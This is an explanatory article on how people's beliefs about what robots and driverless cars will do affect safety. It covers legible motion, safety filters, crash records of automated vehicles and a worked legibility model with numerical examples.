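# Safety that depends on what people believe a robot will do: legible motion, intent signals and limits on human beliefs in safety filters

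## How a person's belief about a robot becomes a safety problem

The engineering that protects people around robots and self-driving vehicles deals mostly with physical quantities such as the machine's distance, speed and force. But people near a machine also act on a guess about what it will do next. If they guess wrong, they can walk into danger even when the machine has followed every rule about distance and speed. Addressing this problem requires both human–robot interaction research, which studies how people form these guesses, and control engineering, which studies how to prove that a machine will stay safe.

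A driverless car is approaching a crosswalk at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). It slows slightly for a bend just beyond the crosswalk, but it is not going to stop. A pedestrian at the kerb sees the car slow, thinks it is giving way, and steps out.

An accident can happen when a robot acts, a person forms a belief about what the action means, and the person acts on that belief. If the person's belief about what the robot will do is false, this is a case of misread intent. For example, a self-driving car's software controls only the car's motion, while a pedestrian decides whether to step off the kerb based on a belief that no sensor can measure.

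Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* that a vehicle's behaviour carries information about its intention even when nobody means it to communicate, so the car cannot stay out of the chain by sending no signal. In their account, a pedestrian first judges the time gap, which is how long the car would take to arrive at its present speed. If the gap looks too short, the pedestrian waits and gathers evidence that the car is yielding, including how fast the gap shrinks. The gap shrinks by one second every second if the car holds its speed, and by half a second every second if the car brakes evenly to a halt right in front of the pedestrian. By the same formula, when the car is 30 metres away and slowing for the bend at 1 m/s², its gap shrinks by 0.7 seconds every second. That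 rate is between the other two, and the pedestrian cannot tell from it alone whether the car is slowing for the bend or yielding.

In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) built nearly this scene in virtual reality, with a red traffic light in place of the bend. Thirty people stood beside a one-lane road while a car approached. In 24 of every 30 trials the car braked to let them cross, and in the other six it braked to join the queue at the light. It braked harder when yielding (2.43 m/s²) than when joining the queue (1.52 m/s²). People still crossed in 54 to 57 per cent of the trials in which the car was only slowing for the light.

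Most of those crossings began with the car more than 39 metres away, as soon as the gap in front of it opened, so people may have been relying on the gap and not on any belief about yielding. Crossings that began when the car was between 39 and 6 metres away are better evidence of what people believed. In that range, people set off in 7 to 17 per cent of trials when the car was braking for the light and in 21 to 34 per cent when it was yielding, so they could often tell the difference, but not reliably. The 522 traffic-light trials produced 14 collisions, even after the researchers excluded one participant whom the car hit in 17 of 18 trials. In 11 of the 14, the car had flashed its headlights, an intent signal (a light, display, sound or deliberate movement meant to tell people what a robot will do) that British road users commonly take to mean "go ahead". People may take more chances with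 virtual cars because they can't be hurt, but misinterpretation is also among the most common causes of pedestrian accidents on real roads, according to *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*.

### Whose belief, and about whom

Three beliefs are easy to confuse here. The human's belief about the robot is the set of probabilities a person gives to the robot's possible next actions or goals. For example, a pedestrian thinks it 90 per cent likely that a car is stopping. The robot's belief about the human is its estimate of what the person will do, such as when the car's software puts the chance that the pedestrian will step out at 10 per cent. A second-order belief is a belief about another's belief, which here means the robot's estimate of what the person believes the robot will do. In this example, the software estimates that the pedestrian thinks a stop 30 per cent likely.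 That estimate is far too low, and the pedestrian steps into the road because they are 90 per cent sure the car is stopping.

When robotics researchers write about beliefs and safety, they often mean the robot's beliefs. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) simulates a car that must infer whether the figure ahead is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and which of nine points that person is heading for. The model has no variable for what the person expects of the car. *Toward Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (2021) comes closer, with a simulated self-driving car that tracks the probability that a pedestrian is aware of the danger, but awareness of danger is not quite the same as an expectation about the car. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström argue that any robot meant to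 make its goal clear needs the full second-order belief, because it cannot access the observer's own belief and can only model how the observer interprets its actions.

What the observer infers depends on two properties of the robot's motion. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the robot's goal can infer it from the motion. Predictability is how closely the motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that the two can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare predictable motion to the usual scrawl people use in a diary, which their friends would expect, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting they use in a note for a stranger. The car's slowing at the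 bend is predictable, because anyone who knows it will drive on would expect it to slow there, but it is illegible, because an observer who doesn't know could explain the slowing just as well by a stop.

Not all roboticists count this as a matter of safety. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as the avoidance of unsafe physical states and places legibility and predictability under the human perception of safety. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) also treats safety and intelligibility as separate dimensions, although it grants that poorly communicated hazards can draw people into unsafe positions. In the crosswalk example, the pedestrian stepped out because they felt perfectly safe, which suggests that perceived and physical safety are more closely linked than either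 scheme implies.

### What a safety filter checks

Control engineers describe physical safety in terms of states, which are lists of numbers such as the positions and speeds of a car and a pedestrian. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, for example every state in which the car and pedestrian overlap. An action that causes no failure now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the basic problem of the field. For example, a car moving at 10 metres per second towards a person one metre ahead has not hit them yet, but it cannot brake in time. Engineers therefore work with a safe set, the states from which some available control keeps the system out of the failure set permanently.

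A planner proposes actions for reaching a goal. A safety filter checks each proposed action at runtime and changes any that would take the system out of the safe set. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) divide the filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy known to keep the system safe, and a rule for intervening.

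One common way to build the monitor is a barrier function, usually written *h*. It is non-negative on a safe set, and the filter limits how fast it may fall. For a car heading towards something that stands still in its lane, a natural *h* is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. Say the brakes can manage 6 m/s². From 10 metres per second the car then needs 8.3 metres to stop, so at a distance of 30 metres *h* is 21.7. The filter enforces a single inequality:

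ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is any function that is zero at zero and grows with *h*. The simplest choice is α(h) = h, with time in seconds. When *h* is 21.7 metres, the filter lets it fall by up to 21.7 metres per second. If the car is moving at a steady 10 metres per second, *h* falls by only 10 metres per second, so the filter does nothing. When *h* is 5 metres, it may fall by at most 5 metres per second, so a car still moving at 10 metres per second has to brake at about 3 m/s². When *h* is zero, it may not fall at all, so it never turns negative and the car never leaves the safe set.

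Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain why the inequality has this form. Some earlier conditions did not allow *h* to fall anywhere in the safe set, which is far stricter than safety requires. With the newer condition, the filter can solve a small optimisation problem at each moment to find the control closest to the planner's proposal that satisfies the inequality. The guarantee is a theorem that holds if the model of how things move is right, which is a fairly modest assumption for the car and a parked van.

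### Anything at all, or only what is sensible

Unlike a parked van, a pedestrian can step into the car's path. Suppose someone standing at the kerb can be there half a second after deciding to go. The car covers 5 metres in that time and needs 8.3 metres to stop. If the person sets off while the car is between 5 and 8.3 metres away, the car can neither stop in time nor get past. Whether the filter has to keep the car out of that stretch depends on what its designers assume about people.

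They can assume the worst, so that the filter guards against anything the person could physically do. Wang and colleagues describe certificates of this sort, which treat the unknown input as an adversary in a game. At the crosswalk, the car would have to slow until its stopping distance was no longer than half a second of travel. That works out at 6 metres per second, about 22 km/h, for every person near a kerb, including the ones who are waiting for a bus. If the person stands closer and needs only a quarter of a second, the limit drops to 3. (These sums leave out the car's length and any delay in reacting, both of which make things worse.)

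*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) names worst-case reasoning as a known cause of what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, explains how this happens in a crowd: the planner inflates the forbidden zone around each pedestrian until the zones block every path, and the robot stands still even though it could have got through. Hu's simulations show how such caution can also keep a car from finishing its task. The car used a safety filter that looked only at the physical state and assumed the pedestrian might take any available action. Over 1,000 trials against a pedestrian trained to cause trouble, the car finished within ten seconds 37.6 per cent of the time, and it avoided both collisions and the road's edge in only 77.7 per cent of trials. A true worst-case filter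 would have been safer, but this one was a neural network's approximation, which doesn't guarantee safety.

Milder caution can also keep a robot from finishing its task in time. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a simulated robot that planned around people's likely movements had no collisions in 300 trials, but it ran out of time in 7 per cent of trials in sparse crowds and 59 per cent in dense ones. Open paths existed, but the planner scored waiting more highly, so this was not strictly freezing.

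Caution can also cause trouble because people interpret it. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) describes trials in which some participants took a robot's near-stop in front of them for hesitation and reported more discomfort. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a bystander might read hesitation as caution, yielding, replanning or a fault. So a filter that brakes the car slightly as a precaution produces the same kind of slowing that led the pedestrian to step into the road.

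The alternative is to trust people to some degree and guard only against what they are likely to do. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a general move towards this approach from early filters that protected against worst-case human decisions. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) have the robot infer how closely a person is following a model of strategic, more or less rational behaviour, and narrow the range of human actions it guards against accordingly. On real traffic data, their monitor was less conservative than traditional methods. Hu's preferred filter also narrows the range, by including the car's belief about the pedestrian in the state it checks. The results are much better, with 94.3 per cent of trials safe and 99.8 per cent completed.

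Safety then depends on the narrowed range being right. In a larger run of 20,000 trials, Hu counted 475 in which the pedestrian did something outside the range that the car had inferred, and 338 of those, about 71 per cent, ended unsafely. Of the other 19,525, about 0.5 per cent ended unsafely. The pedestrian in these trials was an adversary that had learned to keep the car uncertain, so the 475 is a poor guide to how often the inference would fail on ordinary streets. The 71 per cent is more worrying, because it shows how little protection remains once the assumption about the person fails.

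At the crosswalk, the assumption that people act sensibly can fail without anyone being reckless. Suppose the filter rules out stepping in front of a moving car because sensible people don't do that. It is still fairly ordinary for a sensible pedestrian to start walking if they see the car slow and believe there is a 90 per cent chance it will stop. The assumption holds only if the person's belief about the car is true, and the filter doesn't track that belief. A monitor like that of Tian and colleagues can widen the range of actions it allows for when someone departs from the model, but it relies on behaviour to detect the departure, and here the first clear sign may be the step itself, half a second before the person is in the lane.

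A filter that took account of the pedestrian's belief might avoid the choice. It could let the car pass at 10 metres per second when the person is plainly waiting for it to go by, and slow it in good time when the person has probably misread it. It is unclear whether a filter can do this, because its guarantee would rest on an estimate of something nobody can observe. It is also unclear whether it should, because if the pedestrian's belief must stay within stated bounds, the car's software can meet that requirement by changing the belief. The car could do this by braking early and clearly, or by lunging forward so that the pedestrian jumps back on to the kerb.

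## What accident records say about misread intent

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars on its roads to report their crashes, however small. The reports soon showed other drivers repeatedly running into the back of the test cars. One popular explanation was that the cars confused people. Journalists who watched them drive described their movements as unsteady, and others pointed out that they came to a complete stop at stop signs and before turning right on red. A crash is a case of misread intent if the driver behind expected the car to keep rolling and it stopped, and there are enough such crashes to count.

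Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, found that between October 2014 and March 2020 other vehicles struck the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles of automated driving, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers. The human figure comes from a naturalistic study, which put cameras and motion sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers and so recorded minor collisions that drivers don't report to the police. The California reports on the test cars also include minor collisions, so the two figures cover roughly the same kinds of collision.

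Much of the gap comes from where the cars drove. Companies tested them on busy commercial streets and in city centres, where human drivers also get hit more often. On business and industrial streets, human drivers are hit 7.6 times per million miles. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, was then testing mostly around suburban Mountain View and had a rate of 10.4, which Goodall judged too close to the human rate for the difference to be statistically significant. Its rival Cruise tested in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6, but there is no good human figure for streets that dense.

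What remains of the gap is mostly about stopping.

| Hits from behind per million miles | Car stopped | Car moving |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test cars | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial streets | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Human drivers, urban streets | 0.0 | 6.9 |

The urban row rests on about five crashes, so it deserves little weight. Other drivers hit the test cars slightly more often when they were stopped than when they were moving, whereas human-driven cars are hit far more often when moving. On comparable streets, the moving test cars were not hit significantly more often than human-driven cars, but the stopped ones were hit about five times as often. Goodall concluded that if the test cars' behaviour contributes at all, the likely cause is when and where they stop, not how hard they brake.

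Misreading could explain this. A driver waiting to turn right behind a test car might look left, see a gap, assume the test car has taken it, and pull forward into its bumper. Many of the test cars were turning right when someone hit them, although Goodall had no figure for right turns by human drivers to compare. But the rates are per mile, not per stop. A car that stops twice as often, or waits twice as long each time, gives inattentive drivers twice as many chances to hit it, even if every attentive driver understands it perfectly.

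### The newer record

A more recent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo in 13 two-vehicle crashes. That is 0.26 per million miles, 40 per cent lower than the 0.43 for human drivers. Because 13 is a small number, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates is wide, from 0.35 to 1.03. The true rates could therefore be equal, but anything like the nearly fivefold excess in the older data is very unlikely.

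The two studies count different crashes, though. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with police records, which omit most minor bumps, so they had to exclude Waymo's minor bumps too. The three of them read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They excluded 78 per cent of the 736 crashes in their sample, which covered several companies. The excluded crashes included 209 of the 262 front-to-rear ones. Waymo's cars may therefore still get many light bumps from behind. The study suggests only that they don't get more of the rear-end hits that people would report to the police.

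Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles on surface streets. Its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes in which someone reported an injury, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers over the same distance. (Either car may have been the one behind.) For collisions between vehicles at intersections, the numbers were 15 and 404. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the total is about 180, so front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. The share is higher because Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes of other kinds. This explains how a car can be hit from behind less often than a human driver and still seem to attract rear-end crashes.

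*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, in the same data, injury crashes overall were 82 per cent below the human level and injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 per cent below it. Bryan Reimer, an automated-vehicle researcher at MIT, cautions in the article that the software keeps changing, so miles driven years ago may be a poor guide to how today's car performs. The figures also exclude freeways, where California barred Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure.

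Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 driverless Waymo crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026, all of which injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In half of those 48, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. In 13 it was moving, in 6 it had stopped to yield to a pedestrian or another vehicle, in 4 it was picking up or dropping off a passenger, and in the last one a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic.

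Misread intent isn't needed to explain the crash involving the speeding car, and drivers expect cars to stop at red lights. The six yielding cases are more likely to involve misread intent, since the driver behind may not have seen any reason to stop. The review also describes a Waymo in Phoenix that braked and changed lanes when a dog ran into the road, and another that stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In both cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

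Odd behaviour can also cause a crash without anyone misreading intent. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not cleared to use, and it stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles drove around it over the next two minutes. A fifth, a Honda SUV, tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. The SUV's driver was going around the Waymo, so presumably understood that it was not about to move, and the hazard was where it had stopped.

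### What a crash report shows about belief

Suppose one driver glances down at a phone and rolls into the car in front. Another sees the car in front start to move when the light turns green, assumes it will keep going, and hits it. The damage is the same, and both crashes go under the same category on the accident form. To tell them apart, an investigator would want to know where each driver was looking, when they braked, and what they later said they had expected.

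Crash reports rarely record what people expected a vehicle to do. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, had a language model answer 25 questions about each of 970 California reports filed up to March 2026. In the largest group, 266 reports (27 per cent), someone hit a stopped automated car from behind. The other vehicle's speed was missing from 88 per cent of the reports, and the automated car's speed from 76 per cent. Speed would be useful because a driver who hits a stationary car at 30 miles per hour probably never saw it, while one who had also stopped and bumps it at 4 miles per hour probably expected it to go, or let a foot slip off the brake.

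The company that made or operates the car also writes the report, normally without a police investigation. The model blamed the other road user in 83 per cent of cases, but Alam and colleagues warn against treating these judgements as the truth about what caused the crashes. Even if they were all right, blame would be a poor guide to what the other road user expected the car to do, because a driver who follows too closely is at fault whether or not the car in front did something strange.

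Researchers have still tried to find violated expectations in these accounts. The most thorough attempt is *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* (Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues, 2026), funded by the US Department of Transportation. The researchers converted each written account of 555 Waymo and Cruise crashes from 2014 to 2023 into a chronological sequence, using a list of 52 possible events. In a typical sequence, the automated car turns right, stops and yields, and then a second vehicle hits it.

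They then measured the difference between any two crashes as the fewest points needed to edit one sequence into the other. Adding or deleting an event counts as one point, and swapping one event for another counts as two. A crash with the same events as the example, minus the yielding, would be at a distance of one from it. An algorithm grouped the crashes into 13 clusters, each centered on the real crash that was closest overall to the others in its cluster. For comparison, the researchers did the same with 39,270 crashes of ordinary vehicles from a national database, which already records events in order.

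The clearest contrast was in turning crashes, where human drivers mostly collided at an angle with a vehicle coming from another direction. The automated cars were mostly hit from behind, in 89 per cent of the right-turn crashes and 83 per cent of the left-turn ones. In one account that Andriola and colleagues quote, a Waymo started forward when a red light turned green, then stopped to yield to oncoming traffic, and the car behind hit it at about 5 miles per hour. The driver behind may have expected the Waymo to keep going.

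The two turning groups account for 76 of the 555 crashes, about 14 per cent, and the researchers conclude that violated expectations played a role in these groups. They conclude the same about another 36 crashes between vehicles crossing paths. In most of those, a human driver ran a stop sign or a red light, so the software's prediction failed, and the crashes provide little evidence about people misreading machines. In one of the 36, the automated car drove through a green light into the path of a fire engine with its emergency lights on. The fire engine's driver presumably expected the car to give way, so that crash could count as a person misreading a machine.

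The 76 is weaker evidence of misread intent than it looks, because it is the size of two groups that the algorithm formed from what the vehicles did. Nobody established for each crash that the driver behind had expected something else, and the researchers note that the accounts contain no information about the automated car's hesitation or the human response to it. The coding reliably shows that the cars tended to stop in the middle of turns and that people then hit them. It is reasonable to infer that these people had a false belief about what the car would do, but the coding does not show this directly.

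Their introduction also repeats a much bolder claim, which they attribute to a 2016 study, that the more than 80 per cent of crashes where the other party was at fault were ultimately caused by the automated car behaving differently from what that party expected. Nothing in the crash reports could support this claim, which assumes that every careless driver was surprised by the car.

### The bus in Mountain View

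One early crash is unusual because Google, which was testing the car, described what each party had expected. On 14 February 2016, its Lexus SUV was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, with a test driver at the wheel. The car was going to turn right at the next junction, where the right-hand lane is wide enough for two lines of cars. It moved to the right side of that lane to get past traffic waiting to go straight on, as human drivers commonly do.

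The Lexus stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. According to Google's report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the light then turned green and a few cars passed on the left. The Lexus began to edge back towards the middle of the lane to get around the sandbags. The test driver saw a city bus approaching in the mirror, expected it to slow down or stop, and did not intervene. About three seconds later, the Lexus hit the side of the bus. The Lexus was moving at less than 2 miles per hour and the bus at about 15, and nobody was hurt.

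Google explained the collision in its monthly report on the project. The software had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield, because the Lexus was ahead of it, and the test driver had predicted the same. Google supposed that the bus driver had assumed the Lexus would stay where it was. The company accepted some responsibility, since there would have been no collision if its car had not moved.

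The crash therefore required at least two false predictions, and only one of them was a person misreading the machine. The software predicted that the bus would yield without checking whether its driver expected the car to move. A bus driver will make room for a car only if they think it is about to pull out, and this car had been standing still behind sandbags while other traffic went by. An estimate of what the driver believed (a second-order belief) might have put the chance of yielding much lower. Google made a simpler change, which was to have the software expect buses and other large vehicles to be less likely to yield than cars. This corrects the software's prediction about the bus but does not change what the bus driver believes the car will do.

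Even in this well-documented case, the evidence is weakest for what the bus driver believed. Google had logs of its software's predictions and could ask its own test driver, but its account of the bus driver's belief was a guess.

### Machines that start without warning

Factories have dealt with a related mistake for much longer. A worker reaches into a machine that looks switched off, and it moves. Engineers call this unexpected start-up, which ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, defines as any start-up that creates a risk to people because it is unexpected. It can happen because of a fault in the controls, someone pressing the wrong button, or the power coming back after a cut. It can also happen when the machine is working normally. A robot arm waiting for its next part looks just like one that has been shut down. The standard notes that an automatic start in normal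 operation is not unintended, but may still be unexpected to the operator.

That note in ISO 12100 describes misread intent fairly precisely. The machine follows its program, and the person gets hurt because they believed it would stay still.

Deaths from industrial robots seem to fit the pattern of misread intent. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched national records of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots. In 78 per cent of them, the robot struck the worker while operating under its own power, and many of those deaths happened during maintenance. Someone repairing a robot has usually gone inside its safety fence and has good reason to think that it won't move. But the workers who died can't be asked what they expected, and they may have known that the robot was live and misjudged its reach, or taken a chance to save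 time.

Machine safety rules protect workers by preventing unexpected start-up, not by helping them guess more accurately what a machine will do. ISO 14118 deals entirely with preventing such start-ups, mainly through ways to cut off a machine's energy and release whatever is stored in springs, raised parts or compressed air. In the United States, the lockout/tagout rule requires the employer to have the power isolated before anyone services a machine that could start unexpectedly. The worker normally puts a personal lock on the switch, keeps the key, and checks that the machine is de-energized before touching it. The worker can then be right to believe that the machine won't move, because it can't. This approach doesn't work for a car approaching a crosswalk, which has to keep moving among people who are guessing what it will do.

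### How large a share

No data set records whether people held false beliefs, so any figure must be an estimate that involves a good deal of judgement. There are three ways to make one from the crashes of automated cars.

The first is to add up the crashes whose circumstances make a misreading likely. The best candidates are the 6 of the 78 serious Waymo crashes in which the Waymo was yielding, or 8 per cent. Adding all 13 hits on a moving car and the 4 at passenger stops raises the share to 29 per cent, though some of those drivers were surely just not looking. The 24 hits at stop signs and lights could include a few more misreadings, such as by drivers who expected a rolling stop, but Understanding AI does not separate the signs from the lights.

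A second estimate is 14 per cent, the share of turning crashes in the study by Andriola and colleagues. It excludes another 31 per cent of crashes, in which the car had slowed or stopped without turning. The researchers think human expectations matter in those too, but ordinary inattention explains them about equally well.

The third way assumes that distracted drivers run into human-driven and automated cars at about the same rate, if both stop equally often. Any excess must then come from something about the automated cars. In Goodall's data, other drivers hit stopped test cars 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for human-driven cars on business streets. The excess of 7.1 is about 41 per cent of all hits from behind, and hits from behind were 73 per cent of all crashes in automated mode, so the excess is about 30 per cent of all crashes in that mode. This figure is generous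 because the excess also includes any hits that resulted from the automated cars stopping more often.

The same subtraction on the IIHS figures leaves nothing, because Waymo's cars were not hit from behind in police-reportable crashes at a higher rate than human-driven cars. People may still misread Waymo's cars. They misread human drivers too, and the human rate already includes those crashes, so the subtraction can only show the additional misreading that comes from the car being a machine.

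The estimates suggest that misread intent plausibly explains between a tenth and three tenths of the reported crashes of automated cars. The upper end applies to early test cars and to bumps at walking pace. For today's driverless taxis and for crashes that injure people, a share near a tenth seems more likely, though even that rests partly on guesses about what drivers were thinking. The newer data do not support the stronger claim that accidents with these cars generally happen because people misread them.

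Waymo counts 7 injury crashes with pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 93. Seven crashes are too few to make it worth calculating the share that involved misread intent. A pedestrian who steps out because they wrongly think the car is stopping enters these statistics only if the car then fails to stop in time, and nobody publishes a count of the cases where it does stop.

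## Motion that reveals its goal

Crash reports rarely record what people expected a machine to do, but researchers can ask people this in a laboratory. For more than a decade, roboticists have shown people a robot reaching for one of two objects and timed how long the viewers take to tell which object it is reaching for. Many of these experiments test legible motion, which reveals the robot's goal early. If a machine's ordinary movements could do this, fewer people would act on a false belief about where it is going.

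To plan motion that reveals its goal, software needs an observer model, a formula or learned model that predicts what a person will infer from a robot's motion and signals. The standard one comes from Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's work on legibility and predictability, and Dragan and Srinivasa derive it in full.

### From efficient motion to a probability

People tend to see movement as aimed at a goal, and they expect whoever is moving to reach it without much waste. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action. Even infants show surprise when an action doesn't make sense given its goal. Observers can also use the principle to infer a goal from a movement. If a hand moves towards a green cup and away from a red one, the green cup is the better guess, because moving away from the red cup would be a wasteful way to reach it.

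Quantifying this requires a cost function, *C*, which assigns a cost to every possible path. The simplest cost is the path's length. *C* represents what the observer expects the robot to minimise, which may differ from what the robot's engineers intended.

The derivation begins with Bayes' rule. Before the robot moves, the observer gives each goal some probability. After seeing the start of the robot's path, the observer multiplies each goal's probability by the chance of seeing that path if the robot were heading to that goal. This chance is the share of all possible routes to the goal that begin with the observed path.

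The observer expects the robot to take an efficient route, but a slightly wasteful one shouldn't be astonishing, so its probability can't be zero. The model makes a route's probability proportional to exp(−C), so each extra unit of cost C divides the probability by about 2.7.

There are infinitely many routes to add up. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sum by taking only the cheapest way to finish and multiplying by a constant, which is the same for every goal and so drops out. What remains is short:

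P(G | path so far) = P(G) · exp(−E_G) / Z

E_G = C(path so far) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)

Here S is where the robot started, Q is where it is now, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching goal G from either point. Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. E_G is the extra cost that the path so far would imply if G were the goal. It equals the cost of the path from S to Q, plus the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, minus the lowest cost of getting from S to G. E_G is zero if the robot has moved towards G as efficiently as possible, and the probability of G falls exponentially as E_G grows.

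The term for the path already travelled is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This observer would therefore hold the same belief about the goal whether the robot reached Q in a straight line or drove in circles first. A real person would probably start to wonder about a robot that drove in circles.

### Two goals, with numbers

A robot starts at (0, 0), and its two possible goals are at (−1, 4) and (1, 4), each 4.12 metres away. The cost function is path length, and the observer initially thinks the goals are equally likely.

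Suppose the robot drives straight towards the left goal. After 2 metres it has 2.12 metres left, so the extra distance for the left goal is zero. If it were going to the right goal, it would still have 2.54 metres to travel, or 4.54 in all, which is 0.42 more than the straight route from the start. The probability of the left goal is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−0.42)), or 0.60. The robot is almost halfway there by the most efficient route, but the observer's guess is only a little better than chance.

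That probability depends on how strongly the observer expects efficiency. If each wasted metre counts three times as much, the 0.42 becomes 1.25 and the probability rises to 0.78. The theory does not fix this weight, so someone has to fit it to real people. A weight of one is probably too low for this scene, since the observer would give the left goal a probability of only 0.88 even when the robot was standing on it. With a weight of three, that probability is 0.998.

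Now suppose the robot spends its first 2 metres swinging out to (−1.2, 1.6) before it turns towards the left goal. From there the left goal is 2.41 metres away and the right goal 3.26. The whole trip to the left goal is 0.29 metres (7 per cent) longer than the straight route, while a trip to the right goal through the same point would be 1.13 metres longer than the straight route there. The probability of the left goal is therefore 0.70, or 0.93 with the heavier weight.

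| After 2 metres of travel | Straight to the left goal | Swinging out first |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost if the goal is left | 0 | 0.29 |
| Extra cost if the goal is right | 0.42 | 1.13 |
| Probability of left, cost weight 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Probability of left, cost weight 3 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Length of the whole trip | 4.12 m | 4.41 m |

Under the formula, a car that slows gently before the crosswalk barely changes the pedestrian's belief about whether it will stop, because slowing gently is close to the most efficient motion whether the car is going to stop or drive on. A pedestrian who is used to drivers giving way will still expect this car to give way.

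### Scoring a whole movement

A single probability describes one moment. To compare whole movements, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal over time and give the early part more weight:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The usual weight f(t) is the time remaining, so it shrinks steadily to zero when the robot arrives. Half of the total weight falls in the first 29 per cent of the movement. In the example, at constant speed and with the heavier cost weight, the straight path scores 0.68 and the path that swings out scores 0.78.

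Predictability has a simpler measure, exp(−C), which is highest for the path with the lowest C. The detour is more legible than the straight path but scores lower on this measure. Again with the heavier weight, even an observer who knew that the robot was going left would find the detour less than half as likely as the straight path.

To test whether people agree with these scores, Dragan and Srinivasa showed slowed-down videos to 432 people online. In each video, a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects close together, either directly or with an exaggerated curve. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They earned more points for answering sooner, but none for a wrong answer. The curved motion averaged 6.75 points and the direct motion 5.73, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. The difference is statistically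 significant but small, as the type of motion explained about 2 per cent of the variation in points.

Other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Direct motion scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the result varied across the three characters. It clearly held for the dot. The paper reports that it held for the human too, although the printed p-value is 0.28, which may be a misprint for 0.028. For HERB, the curved reach matched people's expectations at least as well as the direct one.

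The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it reached around the side. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The cost function is supposed to describe what the observer expects, but each person seemed to have a different one. These differences probably explain much of why the effect was small, and they are a problem for any safety guarantee based on a single formula for all observers.

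### How far to exaggerate

A planner has to generate a legible movement, which takes more than a score for ranking existing ones. Dragan and Srinivasa did this with trajectory optimisation in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013). Their software represents a movement as a list of waypoints and starts with the most predictable movement, which in open space is a straight line. It calculates how a small shift in each waypoint would change the legibility score, moves each waypoint slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. A smoothing term spreads each change along the path so that the path bends without kinks.

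When a robot is choosing between two objects, its path gradually bows outwards, away from the object it isn't reaching for. Animators have long exaggerated movements in this way to make them readable, but here the exaggeration came from optimizing the legibility score, without anyone programming it in. The closer together the objects are, the more the path has to bend. But when the goal is the middle of three objects in a row, the straight path is already the most legible, because a bend to either side would suggest that the robot is reaching for one of the others.

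The optimiser can also reduce clearance to make the robot's goal clearer. In one scene, it moved the path much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that side distinguished the two goals. If the obstacle were a person, the robot would make its goal clearer by passing closer to them. A legible planner therefore still needs something else to enforce distance.

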